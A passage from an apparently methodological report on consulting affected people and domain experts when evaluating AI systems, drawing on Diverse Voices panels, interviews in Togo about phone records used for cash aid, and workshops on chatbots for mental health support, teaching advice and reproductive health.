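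The industry review suggests that companies currently seek domain experts from outside. Developers of medical AI, for instance, bring in clinicians and medical ethicists. But companies mostly involve end users later, to find faults in a system whose design is already settled.

### Choosing among the missing groups

Even a modest evaluation may have more gaps in expertise than its budget can fill. Diverse Voices, a method that the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab developed in 2015, offers a way to choose which to fill first. In this method, small panels of experiential experts criticise draft policy documents on technology. Facilitators first list the groups that the technology could affect, directly or indirectly, by imagining how people will use it over time. They then prioritise groups that could suffer serious harm and are unlikely to be heard some other way.

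Evaluators need to choose which panels to run because one panel took about 80 hours of facilitators' time. At that rate, three panels would take about 240 hours and seven would take about 560.

The Lab applied the rule to a paper on how governments could promote automated driving. The facilitators began with seven candidate groups and kept three:

| Candidate group | Chosen? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
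| Young people | Yes | Automated cars might give them more independence |
| People who do not drive | Yes | The cars might raise safety concerns for them |
| People on extremely low incomes | Yes | It was unclear who would benefit from the technology |
| Older people | No | Advocacy groups already represented them reasonably well |
| Fleet drivers | No | Advocacy groups already represented them reasonably well |
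| People with disabilities | No | None |
| People in rural areas | No | None |

The facilitators evidently used the rule to guide their judgement rather than as a formula. Lack of other representation influenced the choice more than potential harm did, since it removed two groups. The facilitators chose young people because of a possible benefit, and people on very low incomes because of an open question. A team that ranked the groups by potential harm alone might well have kept the fleet drivers, whose jobs were at risk. The method's designers accept that other ethical principles could produce other panels, and ask only that facilitators be open about their reasons.

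The rule does correct one bias in the map. Groups that have organised leave more records, so a literature review is more likely to find them. Bray and Dominici report that people near new data centres in five American states have organised, gone to court and rewritten local ordinances. If two data centres were equally noisy, the rule would favour the neighbours without a residents' association, who are harder to find.

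### The panel on race that nobody convened

An earlier Diverse Voices project shows how a reasonable choice of groups can still miss something. The Lab convened panels on people with disabilities, people with experience of prison, and women for a paper on augmented reality, which adds digital information to a person's view of their surroundings.

After the paper came out, the augmented reality game Pokémon Go became popular. It sent players to unfamiliar places, possibly at night, where they pointed their phones around. Ryan Calo, the paper's lead author, observed that many young men of colour were not comfortable doing this. The paper had not anticipated the problem. Calo later suggested that facilitators might consider always running a panel on race, because so many technologies turn out to have racial effects in American society.

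Calo also pointed out that the panelists were a diverse group. Some of them may have had the relevant knowledge, but each panel had been asked to speak about something else. A map that records only the participants' characteristics would not show this gap. A safer approach is to give race its own row, with a question such as "Who might be in danger if they use this in public?", and then to check that someone has asked people who can answer it.

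Calo's suggestion rests on hindsight about a single product, and nobody can know whether a panel on race would have foreseen the problem. If a team can run only three panels and one is always on race, only two are left for all other groups. That may still be worthwhile in the United States, but in other countries a permanent panel on caste or religion might make more sense.

### How many experts are enough

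*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares official guidance with practice and finds that the guidance calls for multiple lived experiences and multiple professional ones. Including one affected person is therefore too few, but the guidance does not specify how many are enough. Diverse Voices recommends at least three groups, each with a panel of three to six people. Its designers do not claim that such a panel represents a group or finds every problem, and they call for research on when additional panels stop producing new insights.

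If a fraction *p* of a group would raise a particular concern when asked, and an evaluator asks *n* members chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them raises it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of the group with the concern | 3 people | 6 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |

A panel of six will therefore almost certainly hear about a concern that half the group shares, but will probably miss one that affects one person in twenty. Real panels depart from these assumptions because facilitators do not recruit at random and one member's story may prompt another's. The calculation also applies only to discovering a concern. To estimate how common it is, an evaluator would need a much larger sample.

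The right number of people to consult therefore depends on the harm. Six neighbours may be enough to learn that a data centre hums at night, but a group that small would be a weak basis for ruling out a rare but serious effect, such as a chatbot encouraging a few vulnerable users to harm themselves.

### Who draws the map

Whoever maps the expertise decides which questions to include and which absences count as gaps. Diverse Voices leaves most of these decisions to facilitators and acknowledges that their blind spots could affect the result. Personal networks are another source of bias. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, drew on interviews with twelve technical and policy specialists recruited through personal networks. This is a common and efficient way to find interviewees, but an evaluator who looked for missing experts this way would mostly find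 people like those already taking part.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, offers one alternative. According to its *Members of the Indigenous and local knowledge task force*, IPBES called for nominations to the task force, and a panel of experts from many disciplines selected the members, aiming for a wide spread across the five UN regions. Members serve as individual experts and do not represent any organisation. Open nominations can bring in people whom the selectors have never met, though the selectors still decide who joins. Having members serve as individuals suits a body that wants people's knowledge, but it would be much less suitable for one that wanted a community's consent, since nobody has authorised the members to give it.

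An evaluator with fewer resources could show a draft of the map to the first few experiential experts and ask what is wrong with it. A neighbour of the data centre might mention the school across the road, or object that the question "What is it like to live beside?" leaves out the people who work there at night. Each round can add questions as well as people, and the evaluator will have to redraw the map anyway once the system is in use. Somebody still has to write the first version, but if the evaluator publishes it with a reason for each omission, people who are missing from it have something specific to object to, provided they hear about the evaluation.

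## Fieldwork and interviews

The interviewer in a semi-structured interview works from a list of topics but can follow up unexpected answers. This makes interviews better than questionnaires for discovering what the designers overlooked, because a questionnaire can offer only the answers its designers thought of. Interviewers who also do fieldwork spend time where people live or work, which helps them understand what the answers mean.

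For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, the Togo study behind Kahn and Kohli's five steps, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2025) interviewed villagers about the phone records that the government had used to target cash aid. The study is not about generative AI, but anyone evaluating a chatbot also has to ask people about a system whose workings those people cannot see. Kahn and colleagues report which of their questions failed.

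The aid programme, Novissi, sent money to the phones of people in Togo's 200 poorest cantons, which are roughly equivalent to counties. Applicants registered on a basic mobile phone. The programme's model estimated poverty from phone records, which list the two phone numbers involved in each call or text, the time, and the mast that carried it. The records also cover mobile money (money that people store and send by phone), including amounts and balances.

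### Two sets of questions that failed

Between January and May 2021, the researchers interviewed 16 villagers by phone, for 25 minutes to three hours each. The participants talked at length about Novissi, but many struggled to answer when the researchers then asked how they would feel if the government, researchers, charities or companies had their call locations or account balances. They did not know what a phone company records. Some wrongly assumed it kept the content of their calls, and others were unsure how precisely it tracked their location.

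The list of possible recipients also left out anyone who lived nearby. The participants did not seem especially worried about distant organisations. A team that stopped at this point might have concluded that villagers cared little about privacy.

In December 2022 the researchers spent two weeks in two villages and interviewed 20 people. This time they brought picture cards of the data that phone companies record, which gave participants a clearer idea of it. Drawing on a method called Future Workshops, the researchers then asked how people would and would not like the data to be used. Many said they could not imagine any use for it, good or bad. Kahn and Kohli recall "blank stares" and admit that "we initially got it wrong".

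The two failures had different causes. In 2021 the participants lacked a basic fact about the system, which a picture could supply. In 2022 they had that fact, but answering the question required knowing what analysts can do with data. Kahn and colleagues decided that specialists were better suited to answer it. They would instead ask villagers what happens in a household or a village when information gets out, a subject the villagers knew well.

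### The questions that replaced them

The main fieldwork took seven weeks in three villages, from February to April 2023. The researchers conducted 88 interviews, which brought the total for all three phases to 124. They also went to funerals and markets and joined in the farming. Of the 88 interviews, 32 dealt with privacy, in up to three parts:

1. All 32 participants talked about what they would not want others to know, and why.
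2. Fifteen of them went through the picture cards, which showed mobile money, phone calls, text messages and location. The interviewer asked how they would feel if particular people had each kind of data, including a spouse, the household, the village and the government.
3. Thirteen of those fifteen also listened to four short stories about how the government might use phone records.

Meyebinesso Farida Carelle Pere, the Togolese member of the team, helped make the cards recognisable. The location card showed the map of Togo used in schools, and the phones on the cards were basic handsets rather than smartphones. Participants picked the cards up, pointed at them and rearranged them as they spoke.

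The interviewers read the stories aloud because oral storytelling is common in rural Togo. In two stories, the government used the records to help people, by giving money to the poorest or by not phoning anyone during worship. In the other two, the government used them to force the poorest people to work or to punish those who did not practise a religion. The stories let the researchers check whether villagers disagreed with specialists or had talked about something else.

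Fewer people completed the later parts, partly because many had stopped work to be interviewed and the researchers did not want to keep them long. The other reason was that answers to these parts were so similar that the team judged it had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new.

### What villagers worried about

The information that people most often wanted to hide was about money. Kahn and colleagues counted how many participants raised each concern:

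| Concern | When talking about private matters in general (32 people) | When talking about phone records (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 14 | 4 |
| Jealousy | 9 | 6 |
| Loss of autonomy | 6 | 11 |

Hardship brought shame. Abide, a 38-year-old woman (all names are pseudonyms), was once unable to feed her family for three days and told only her brother-in-law. Prosperity was risky too, because envious neighbours might use witchcraft against anyone doing well. Autonomy mostly meant control over one's own money within a marriage. Meyebinebè, a 42-year-old woman, hid her earnings because her husband would drink them away and beat her.

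When discussing phone records, 11 of the 15 participants worried mainly about people nearby rather than large, distant organisations. The interviewers' list included spouses and neighbours, which helps explain why participants discussed them, but it also included the government, and participants raised shame, jealousy and autonomy themselves. Soumbalo, a 38-year-old man, did not want his wife to see his mobile money transfers because they would reveal an affair, but he was content for the government to see them because "they can't envy me". He minded much less about his wife seeing his call records, since she would not know what he had said.

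Specialists, who focus on surveillance, consent and re-identification, tend to see these risks in the opposite way from the villagers. They treat location as highly revealing. They also regard distance as part of the danger because it goes with concentrated power, whereas most of the villagers saw it as a protection.

Addressing one set of worries can therefore make the other worse. For example, a designer who wanted to limit central power might give the data to a village elder, the sort of person many participants wanted to keep it from. Kahn and colleagues suggest storing the data locally, with strict rules on who in the community can see it and a date after which nobody can use it.

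One participant did share the specialists' main concern, which was surveillance. Djidula, a 60-year-old man, compared the phone to a controlling father and said that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide". The group was too small to show how common this worry is in the villages.

All 13 people who heard the stories approved of the helpful uses and rejected the harmful ones, as most people probably would, since each story stated the government's purpose and the outcome. Their comments on accuracy were more informative. Ten pointed out ways in which phone records could mislead. Soka, a 40-year-old woman, explained that the money in someone's account might belong to another person. An analyst who had only the records could easily miss this possible flaw in the model's measure of poverty.

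### Consent, translation and checking the results

The interviews took place in Ewe, Kabyé, Kotokoli or French, with Togolese interpreters. Before the main interviews, the researchers spent two to five hours with each interpreter going through the questions. They agreed, for example, to say that phone companies "recorded" data rather than "knew" it, because "knew" might suggest that someone was reading it. Local speakers later checked samples of the transcripts and translations.

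Because some participants could not read well, the researchers obtained consent verbally. Refusing could still have been awkward, because a village or canton official had usually helped to recruit the participants, and many chose to talk in public because a private meeting might look secretive. The researchers offered everyone an off-the-record conversation, so that a person could appear to take part without contributing any data. Nobody accepted, which may mean that everyone was willing to contribute, or that some people felt unable to decline even in this way. Interpreters also watched for signs of discomfort that the Americans on the team might miss.

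The researchers sent a draft of the paper to the development committee in each of the three villages. The committees asked for a French translation, and the team discussed the findings with them in several phone calls. This gave people outside the team a chance to correct its interpretation. But the same committees had helped with recruitment, so they were not an independent check on who had been left out.

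Researchers do not always ask for consent first. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) studied how 20 community health workers in Rajasthan, India, communicate. The researchers began each session with an unannounced simulated phone call, recorded it, and asked for consent only afterwards. An ethics board approved this, and anyone who declined could have the recording deleted. The deception had a purpose, since people may handle a call differently if they know it is a test, but it would be much harder to justify in research on what people hide from their spouses.

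### How far the Togo findings go

The counts show that certain concerns exist in three villages, but they do not measure how common those concerns are in Togo. None of the 32 participants had attended high school, so their answers may not resemble those of people in the capital. Eighteen participants did not mention shame, but the interviewers had not asked about it by name, and Kahn and colleagues warn that not mentioning a theme does not mean disagreeing with it.

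A more serious problem is that participants often thought the researchers were connected with Novissi, at least at first. The researchers had told them that taking part would not affect anyone's aid. Kahn and colleagues accept that the misunderstanding may have encouraged people to talk about poverty and to see the government as a source of help, but doubt that it changes their overall conclusions.

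That seems right for the worries about husbands and neighbours, which nobody had an obvious reason to invent. It is less convincing for the lack of worry about the government, because people who hope for aid have a reason not to criticise the government in front of visitors who seem to work with it. That impression was partly right, since according to Kahn and Kohli, some of the team had trained Novissi's model and helped the government run the programme.

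The same difficulty arises when participants depend on an organisation that helps with the research. In *Security at the Border?* (2026), a study of refugees and asylum seekers in the UK, a charity's caseworkers translated when needed. The researchers told participants that the charity's support did not depend on taking part, but they acknowledge that the caseworkers' power over their clients could have affected which stories people told.

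Other research offers some support for the finding about people nearby. *No, I Can't Be a Security Personnel on Your Phone* (Zou, Munyendo and Tweneboah, 2025) draws on 41 interviews in rural Ghana, where people rely on intermediaries to charge their phones and to do things that need a stable network. This often left people worried about what might happen to their devices. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research on location-tracking apps in the United States, in which security specialists worried about companies and the government, while women worried about violent partners.

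### Matching questions to what people know

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), a study of how AI systems explain their output, interviewers gave doctors and teachers a scenario from their own profession and asked what they would do. The doctors, for example, looked at a mock health record. The interviewers reasoned that people without technical training often cannot specify the algorithm they need, but can describe the action they want to take.

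Evaluators can also ask different groups about different parts of a topic. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) is about chatbots refusing requests from people who use them for mental health support. Six users described using chatbots this way. Ten mental health professionals then reviewed real refusals, each accompanied by an account from the person who was refused, and discussed whether the chatbot had responded appropriately. A professional can judge whether a refusal was clinically sensible, but needs the user's account to know whether the user then looked for help elsewhere.

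Some questions require people to understand a technical point. *From Dyad to Triad* (2026) studied what stroke survivors with aphasia, a language impairment, wanted an AI system for rehabilitation to explain. One participant did not respond to direct technical questions about the electrodes that read brain signals. When a facilitator compared the signal to something familiar, the participant answered at once, "tell me what mistake I'm making."

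Explanations like this can also steer participants' answers. One facilitator in the aphasia study introduced privacy by talking about personal secrets, which makes the subject sound intimate before any participant has described it that way. The choice of scenarios has a similar effect, because participants cannot object to a use of their data that no scenario mentions. Participants do not always write the scenarios themselves. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of such methods, describes one group of 21 cases in which experts wrote the scenarios in 19. In 14 of the 21, the people who evaluated the scenarios had not written them, though in another group of 17 cases the writers were also the evaluators in 12.

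Participants in the Togo interviews first spoke freely about what they kept private, then saw the cards, and heard the specialists' concerns last, so those concerns could not influence their earlier answers. An evaluator of a chatbot could likewise ask parents what has changed at home before explaining how the chatbot remembers conversations. The explanation needs to cover only what the next question depends on. Parents need to know that the chatbot keeps a memory before they can say who should be able to see it, but they do not need to know how a language model works.

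### A language model in peer-run mental health services

In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) applied similar techniques to generative AI. They worked with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, an organisation whose staff have recovered from problems such as mental illness or addiction. The organisation was interested in a tool, based on a large language model, that would recommend local services, government benefits and activities for well-being.

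The 26 participants were 16 peer specialists, who provide the support, and 10 service users, who receive it. None of the service users had used generative AI as part of their support, and five had never used it at all. The researchers held nine online workshops, with two to five people in each, and two individual sessions. They kept specialists and service users apart so that each group could speak freely.

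Comic strips served much the same purpose as the cards and stories used in Togo. The first explained what a language model is. Others followed a fictional peer specialist and service user as they used the tool, and showed what it could do, what data it would need and how it would learn from feedback. After each set, participants discussed the opportunities, the risks and ways to reduce the risks. If a group was still confused, the researchers demonstrated a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

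From these discussions, Peng and colleagues identified three ways the tool could fail. The table gives a participant's example of each, with an assessment of whether a test of factual accuracy would detect it.

| Type of failure | Example | Would an accuracy test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | A chatbot gave two wrong web addresses for a housing authority and a phone number that no longer worked | Yes, if the tester has up-to-date local information |
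| Irrelevant | The tool recommends a service in another town that no bus goes to | No, because the service exists |
| Inappropriate | The tool calls the police when someone is in crisis | No, because the problem is the action and not a false statement |

Much of the advice that participants criticised was true. Eight hours of sleep is good for people, but recommending it does not help someone who does not know where she will sleep that night. Peer specialists also objected to clinical words such as "patient", because their work depends on not treating people as patients. A general-purpose model may put someone off by using the word, even if it uses it correctly.

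Participants also described harm to the relationship between peer specialists and service users. A service user may stop trusting a specialist who passes on bad advice from the tool, or might feel that the specialist is typing instead of listening. One specialist wanted success "measured by whether people feel respected" and counted any loss of dignity as a failure, however much time the tool saved.

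An evaluator could turn some of this into pre-release tests. For example, the test cases could include a person with no car, no phone and no money for a gym, and a local peer specialist could judge whether that person could act on the advice. Damage to trust is harder to test in advance because it depends on what happens between two people over time.

The participants did not try the proposed tool, so they were mostly predicting its effects. Peng and colleagues note that this may have limited participants' ability to judge real harms. The comics also included sample risks to start the discussion, so participants may not have thought of every concern unaided. The organisation had already committed to exploring language models before the workshops, which left less room to ask whether it should use them at all.

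The paper does not report how many people raised each concern, and one peer specialist supplies a large share of the quotations. Some specialists also feared that the technology would replace them, which gives them a reason to stress its faults. Faults such as a missing bus route are still problems, whatever the specialists' motives.

### Chatbots and reproductive health

A study of another community shows why evaluators should not assume that everyone shares the Togolese villagers' priorities. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 women and non-binary people who had asked chatbots about subjects such as contraception, the menopause and abortion. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and chose the 18 from 201 eligible people so that the group varied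 in age, ethnicity, choice of chatbot and concern about privacy. Half lived in states that had banned abortion, which became possible after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022.

Nine of the 18 worried that the government might monitor sensitive conversations. They feared, for instance, that a chatbot could flag someone in Texas who asked about abortion. Many of the villagers in Togo had thought of the government as a distant body that might send them money, but a distant government can also do harm, such as by prosecuting someone in a state that bans abortion.

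The worry also depended on the subject. Fifteen of the 18 participants were comfortable with or neutral about using a chatbot for reproductive health in general, but 12 raised legal concerns about abortion. In states that ban abortion, six participants said legal risk would stop them from asking a chatbot about it, and only two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would ask and four would not. An evaluator who asked only about "health data" would have missed this difference.

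All 18 participants were unsure how chatbot companies handle their data. Their ideas about how to delete a conversation included closing the browser and asking the chatbot to delete it. These beliefs are good evidence that people do not understand the companies' practices well enough to give informed consent. An evaluator who wants to know what a company actually does with the data would need to ask its engineers.

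Kaleva and colleagues did not explicitly ask their first three participants about abortion, and only one of them brought it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants regarded abortion as health care, so the interviews include few views from people who oppose it. The study also excluded anyone who had never used a chatbot for these questions, including people who had avoided doing so out of fear.

The interviews also revealed what users had chosen not to ask, which records of their conversations could not show. One woman in Tennessee, where abortion is banned, had wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to because she did not want to share that information.

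## Panels, workshops and feedback on system design

Evaluators who interview people about their lives must then work out what the answers mean for the evaluation. Once they have a draft, they can instead show it to the people it concerns and ask what is wrong with it. The Diverse Voices method does this with small panels of experiential experts. According to the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Diverse Voices* (2017), which introduces a how-to guide, the method aims to improve a policy document at low cost before it reaches policymakers.

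### How a Diverse Voices panel works

The method has seven steps:

1. **Choose a document.** It should be a polished draft that is ready for public comment, and its author should be willing to change it. Facilitators may remove technical footnotes. They may also make the draft look rougher than it is, because people criticise unfinished work more readily.
2. **Recruit at least three panels of three or more people.** At least one member of each panel must live the experience in question. The others can be relatives, or people who work for organisations that serve the group.
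3. **Send out the draft** at least two weeks before the panel meets.
4. **Hold a 90-minute discussion with each panel separately.** Facilitators show video clips and cartoons about the technology and ask for first impressions. They then spend about an hour going through the draft, asking, for example, what mistakes a policymaker might make because of its wording.
5. **Code the transcript.** Facilitators mark the passages that bear on the document, put similar ones together under a label, and group the labels into themes.
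6. **Send the author a memo.** Each point has a title, a summary, supporting quotations and the numbers of the pages it concerns.
7. **Return the revised text to the panelists** before publication, so that they can see what changed and report any concern that remains.

The page numbers in the memo make it easier to act on, because an author told only that a paper ignores poor people still has to work out which sentences to change.

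The author and the panel never meet, so panelists may speak more freely. But the author cannot ask them follow-up questions, and a written summary may not convey how strongly they feel. Facilitators may also misunderstand the panelists. The Lab suggests that panelists could help with the analysis, which would reduce this risk but take more of their time.

### Putting an evaluation plan in the document's place

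The Lab designed Diverse Voices for policy documents, and its published cases do not include evaluation plans or system designs. The method looks well suited to evaluation plans, because a plan is also a text that people can still change, and small choices of wording in it can determine what an evaluation finds.

Suppose an evaluation plan for a benefits chatbot counts an answer as correct if it states the eligibility rules accurately. A panel of claimants might point out that every test question comes from someone with a permanent address, and that an accurate answer telling people to download a form is no use to those without a printer. The memo would attach the first comment to the list of test questions and the second to the definition of a correct answer.

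The evaluator would need to write a plain version of the plan. The two papers in the Lab's case studies had reading levels of about the last year of high school and the second year of college, and an evaluation plan full of statistical terms could be harder to read. A few sample conversations, with the score each would receive, could replace the video clips. The panels should meet before testing starts, because a team that has already paid for testing has a reason to defend the questions it used.

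To review a system design, the panel could look at sketches of the screens and a list of the data the system would use. Companies already collect some feedback at this stage, but they ask a narrow group. In the survey behind *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, AI practitioners mostly involved outsiders by having them try a prototype (42%) or take part in usability testing (41%). Only 11% involved people who are affected but aren't users, although 32% said their system affected such people. A usability test can establish whether a caseworker finds the right button, but it leaves out the claimant whose payment depends on that button.

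### What the panels changed

For the paper on augmented reality, the panel on people with disabilities consisted of a blind person who developed assistive technology, a researcher whose parents were deaf, and someone who worked on accessibility. The draft defined augmented reality as adding information to what a user already perceives. The panel objected that a headset giving spoken directions could replace a blind person's sight rather than add to it.

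The distinction has legal consequences. If augmented reality is defined only as an extra, a government could reasonably require headsets to switch off in public toilets to protect privacy. That rule would leave a blind person who was using a headset to navigate unable to find the way out. The revised definition includes substituting for a missing sense, which strengthens the case for treating such a headset as an assistive device under disability law.

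Members of the panel on women thought that hands-free directions would make them feel safer than staring at a phone, whereas the facilitators had expected women to worry about being watched. The authors added this safety benefit alongside the privacy risk. The panel on people with experience of prison suggested using the technology for prisoners' education. Ryan Calo, the lead author, thought this was a much more powerful example than the one he had planned, training quarterbacks at Stanford.

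In the paper on automated driving, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that governments could encourage automated cars by raising fuel taxes, cutting parking subsidies, enforcing existing laws more strictly and requiring more insurance. The panel on extremely low-income people called these proposals punitive. One panelist could not manage a bus trip to the supermarket with her two small children. She said that if the rules made driving too expensive, she would drive without registration or insurance.

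Smith agreed with much of the criticism, and his draft had already acknowledged that some people might respond this way. But he still thought that driving is too cheap because drivers do not pay for all the harm it causes. The panel of people who do not drive asked why governments should promote automated cars at all, which he considered outside the paper's scope. He said the process had made him more sensitive to other people's perspectives, but he did not change the document. The method calls for sending panelists a revised text, and since there was none, they heard nothing more about it.

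Smith was entitled to disagree about fuel taxes, which is partly a question of values. But the mother was predicting how the policy would work when she described what she would do. An author can reject a panel's advice and still use its predictions, for instance to estimate how many more uninsured drivers a rule would produce. An evaluator who changes nothing could at least send the panel a written reply to each of its points.

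In a third case, which went better, a Washington State committee asked the Lab for help revising the principles that govern how the state's courts acquire and use technology. Panels of formerly incarcerated people, immigrants, people from rural communities and legal professionals commented on the draft. The committee added two principles, on human touch and language access, and made many other changes.

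The two authors who made substantial changes had the closest ties to the method or the most interest in it. Calo and his co-authors were colleagues of the facilitators, and the committee had asked for panels. This suggests that an author's willingness matters a great deal, though three cases are too few to separate its effect from that of the comments' quality. The evidence that the documents improved comes mainly from the Lab and the authors. Nobody gave the same drafts to other reviewers, such as policy specialists, to see whether they would find the same problems.

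### What three panels cost

The three panels on automated driving had ten members in total, each of whom received $150. Each panel takes 80 hours of facilitators' time, and the Lab estimates that a panelist spends about six hours on reading and discussion.

| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitators' time | 3 panels × 80 hours | 240 hours |
| Panelists' time | 10 people × 6 hours | 60 hours |
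| Payments to panelists | 10 people × $150 | $1,500 |

The payment comes to $25 an hour. If the facilitators earned the same rate, their time would cost $6,000, four times as much as the panelists'. Leaving panelists unpaid, as the Lab did in its first project, would therefore cut the combined cost by only a fifth, and would lose people who cannot afford to work for nothing.

These totals exclude the author's time, the venue and transcription. They also don't show differences between groups. For the augmented reality paper, recruitment took 20 hours for the panel on disability, 30 for the one on women and 50 for the one on experience of prison. A team that budgets the same amount for every panel will be tempted to choose the groups that are easiest to reach.

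### Teaching experts write criteria for a chatbot

People can also help write the criteria for judging a system. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks in 2025 as it developed InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, observed about 71 hours of its work and interviewed developers and teaching experts. The teaching experts were domain experts for this chatbot because they advised lecturers, studied teaching or taught classes themselves.

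The developers wanted a second language model to grade the chatbot's answers, because experts could not read them all. They drafted grading criteria from published advice on good practice, but the criteria were generic. The project manager rated them six out of ten and thought experts could raise that to about nine.

The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. After an introduction to the project and the automated judge, the experts edited the draft criteria in a shared document. They then compared the judge's scores with their own opinions of the chatbot's answers, and finally tried the chatbot themselves.

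Pay, spare time and curiosity about AI encouraged the experts to take part. One wanted to be able to tell lecturers that they knew the tool's designers. Another was an AI sceptic who thought the project needed a range of opinions. Trust in the university also mattered, and experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company.

Several experts had trouble keeping track of the task, which was to improve the criteria the judge used to score the chatbot's answers to a lecturer. They tended to think instead about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. One needed time to work out "what we were actually evaluating." For example, if a chatbot advises a lecturer to embarrass students who arrive late, a teaching expert will object to the advice. In the workshop, the expert also had to decide how to word a criterion so that a language model would mark such advice down.

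The experts also wanted more time. One found the session "a bit intense" and would have liked to see the criteria beforehand, to relate them to experience at work. Sending the material two weeks ahead, as in Diverse Voices, would meet that request. Another wanted to reword a criterion and immediately see how the judge's scores changed. The team had no way to do this, so most of the edits were minor.

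Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built PolicyPad, a tool for testing rules for a model's behavior while writing them. They first observed 19 workshops in which nine mental health specialists helped OpenAI write rules for how its models should respond to people's mental health questions. The specialists kept looking for ways to try a rule out quickly. With PolicyPad, a group writes rules together while each member privately checks how a model following those rules would respond.

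Twenty-two specialists in mental health and law wrote rules for a model's behaviour using PolicyPad and a simpler tool. The rules they wrote with PolicyPad differed more from those already published by OpenAI and Anthropic, and some were more specific about when a model should refer someone to a human expert. This difference does not necessarily make the rules good. The specialists also did not write criteria for evaluating a model, but the same setup would suit that task because a person can change a sentence and see its effect.

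### What happened to the experts' criteria

The experts had a smaller role in evaluating InstructAI after the workshops. The team asked them to rate the chatbot's answers against the criteria, but reading whole conversations and justifying every rating proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that they had learned how the experts would judge.

The developers also looked for criteria that distinguished their chatbot from a standard GPT model. The technical lead suggested that a criterion might not be important if most answers scored perfectly on it. That reasoning makes sense for choosing between two models but would be risky in a social impact evaluation. Even if every current model keeps a student's medical history private, the evaluator should still check whether the next model does.

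Szymanski and colleagues did not measure whether the experts' edits made the automated judge more accurate, and they studied only one team at one university. Their account is therefore more useful for identifying problems with such work than for estimating its benefits.

Experts also helped create the chatbot's training data. To collect examples of good advice, the team built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts typed replies to its questions. The team used the resulting conversations, more than 130 in all, as a model for 1,000 synthetic ones. Experts found the repeated questions tiring, and one worried about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might do the same job. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether experts' contributions will go into training, evaluation or a released product, and that experts get regular chances to review how the team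 is using their contributions.

### Which lessons carry over to people without professional training

Tenants or teenagers would probably find the task confusing too, since even people who advise lecturers for a living lost track of what they were evaluating. An evaluator could instead ask tenants to read a chatbot's answers about eviction and explain what is wrong with them. A specialist would then turn those reasons into criteria for automated scoring. Because the specialist might have misunderstood the reasons, the tenants would look at the scores and point out any that seem mistaken.

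More time would help too, but sending documents in advance only works for people who can read them comfortably and have the free time to do so. The Lab acknowledges that Diverse Voices, as it stands, does not suit young children, people with dementia or people with very low literacy. It suggests drawing materials or toys for children. Adults who cannot read well could use picture cards and spoken stories, as in the Togo study.

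Clear consent matters more when people contribute personal stories. A teaching expert may regret giving away a professional technique, but a tenant's account of a dispute could identify her to her landlord.

The teaching experts' motives for taking part transfer least well to other groups. The experts worked with colleagues at an institution they trusted, and learning about the tool could help them in their jobs. A benefits claimant may get nothing comparable from testing a chatbot, and if the invitation comes from the office that pays her, she may wonder what will happen if she criticises the chatbot. Paying participants makes up for the lack of a professional benefit. To address the fear of criticising, the evaluator could recruit through an independent organisation and keep participants' names from the benefits office.

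### Participatory audits

Some researchers go further and ask people without AI training to audit a system. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) defines participatory auditing as judging a system against standards set by the people who experience its effects, rather than by experts.

The University of Glasgow leads a project on participatory audits of predictive and generative AI, with six other universities and 25 partner organisations. The auditors can be anyone without a background in AI, including regulators, domain experts, users and people the system makes decisions about (Di Campli San Vito, 2025). A "participatory" audit may therefore not have included affected people, so readers have to check who the auditors were.

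One of the project's studies, *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026), describes workshops on two health-related tools. One, which NHS Scotland uses, predicts which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help specialists understand the children's bond with a parent or carer. The 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents with a direct connection to the systems. They had to identify the tools' possible impacts, decide how to measure them, and suggest what would help people carry out such audits.

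Participants easily identified impacts, including some missing from existing lists of AI harms, but struggled with measurement. According to University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), they felt daunted by it but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of existing metrics. For example, a parent may suspect that a low score from the speech tool would make families anxious, but measuring that effect requires deciding whom to compare them with and when.

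Participants also changed the form of the audit. The researchers had focused on harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too. They felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a tool, and asked for a third option for impacts that fit neither. For instance, a warning that a patient may soon need hospital care could bring help sooner but also frighten her.

Both tools make predictions rather than generate text. The workshops were also meant to work out how to support auditors, so they were not a full audit of either tool. They still give some support for having affected people identify the impacts and specialists help to measure them.

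### A planted error that participants missed

Rezk and colleagues built a search engine on a copy of Wikipedia, put a fault in it, and tested whether participants would notice. They recruited 21 people, mostly students and university staff, for three workshops of two and a half hours and paid each £40.

They first searched for "famous doctor" with two ranking methods. Keyword matching gave poor results, scoring 0.09 on a standard measure of relevance that runs from 0 to 1. A neural network that interprets meaning scored 1. Participants preferred the neural network's results but still found problems with them. For example, one group asked whether all the doctors were dead men. The relevance score does not measure this kind of problem, because a list of only dead men can still be fully relevant to the query.

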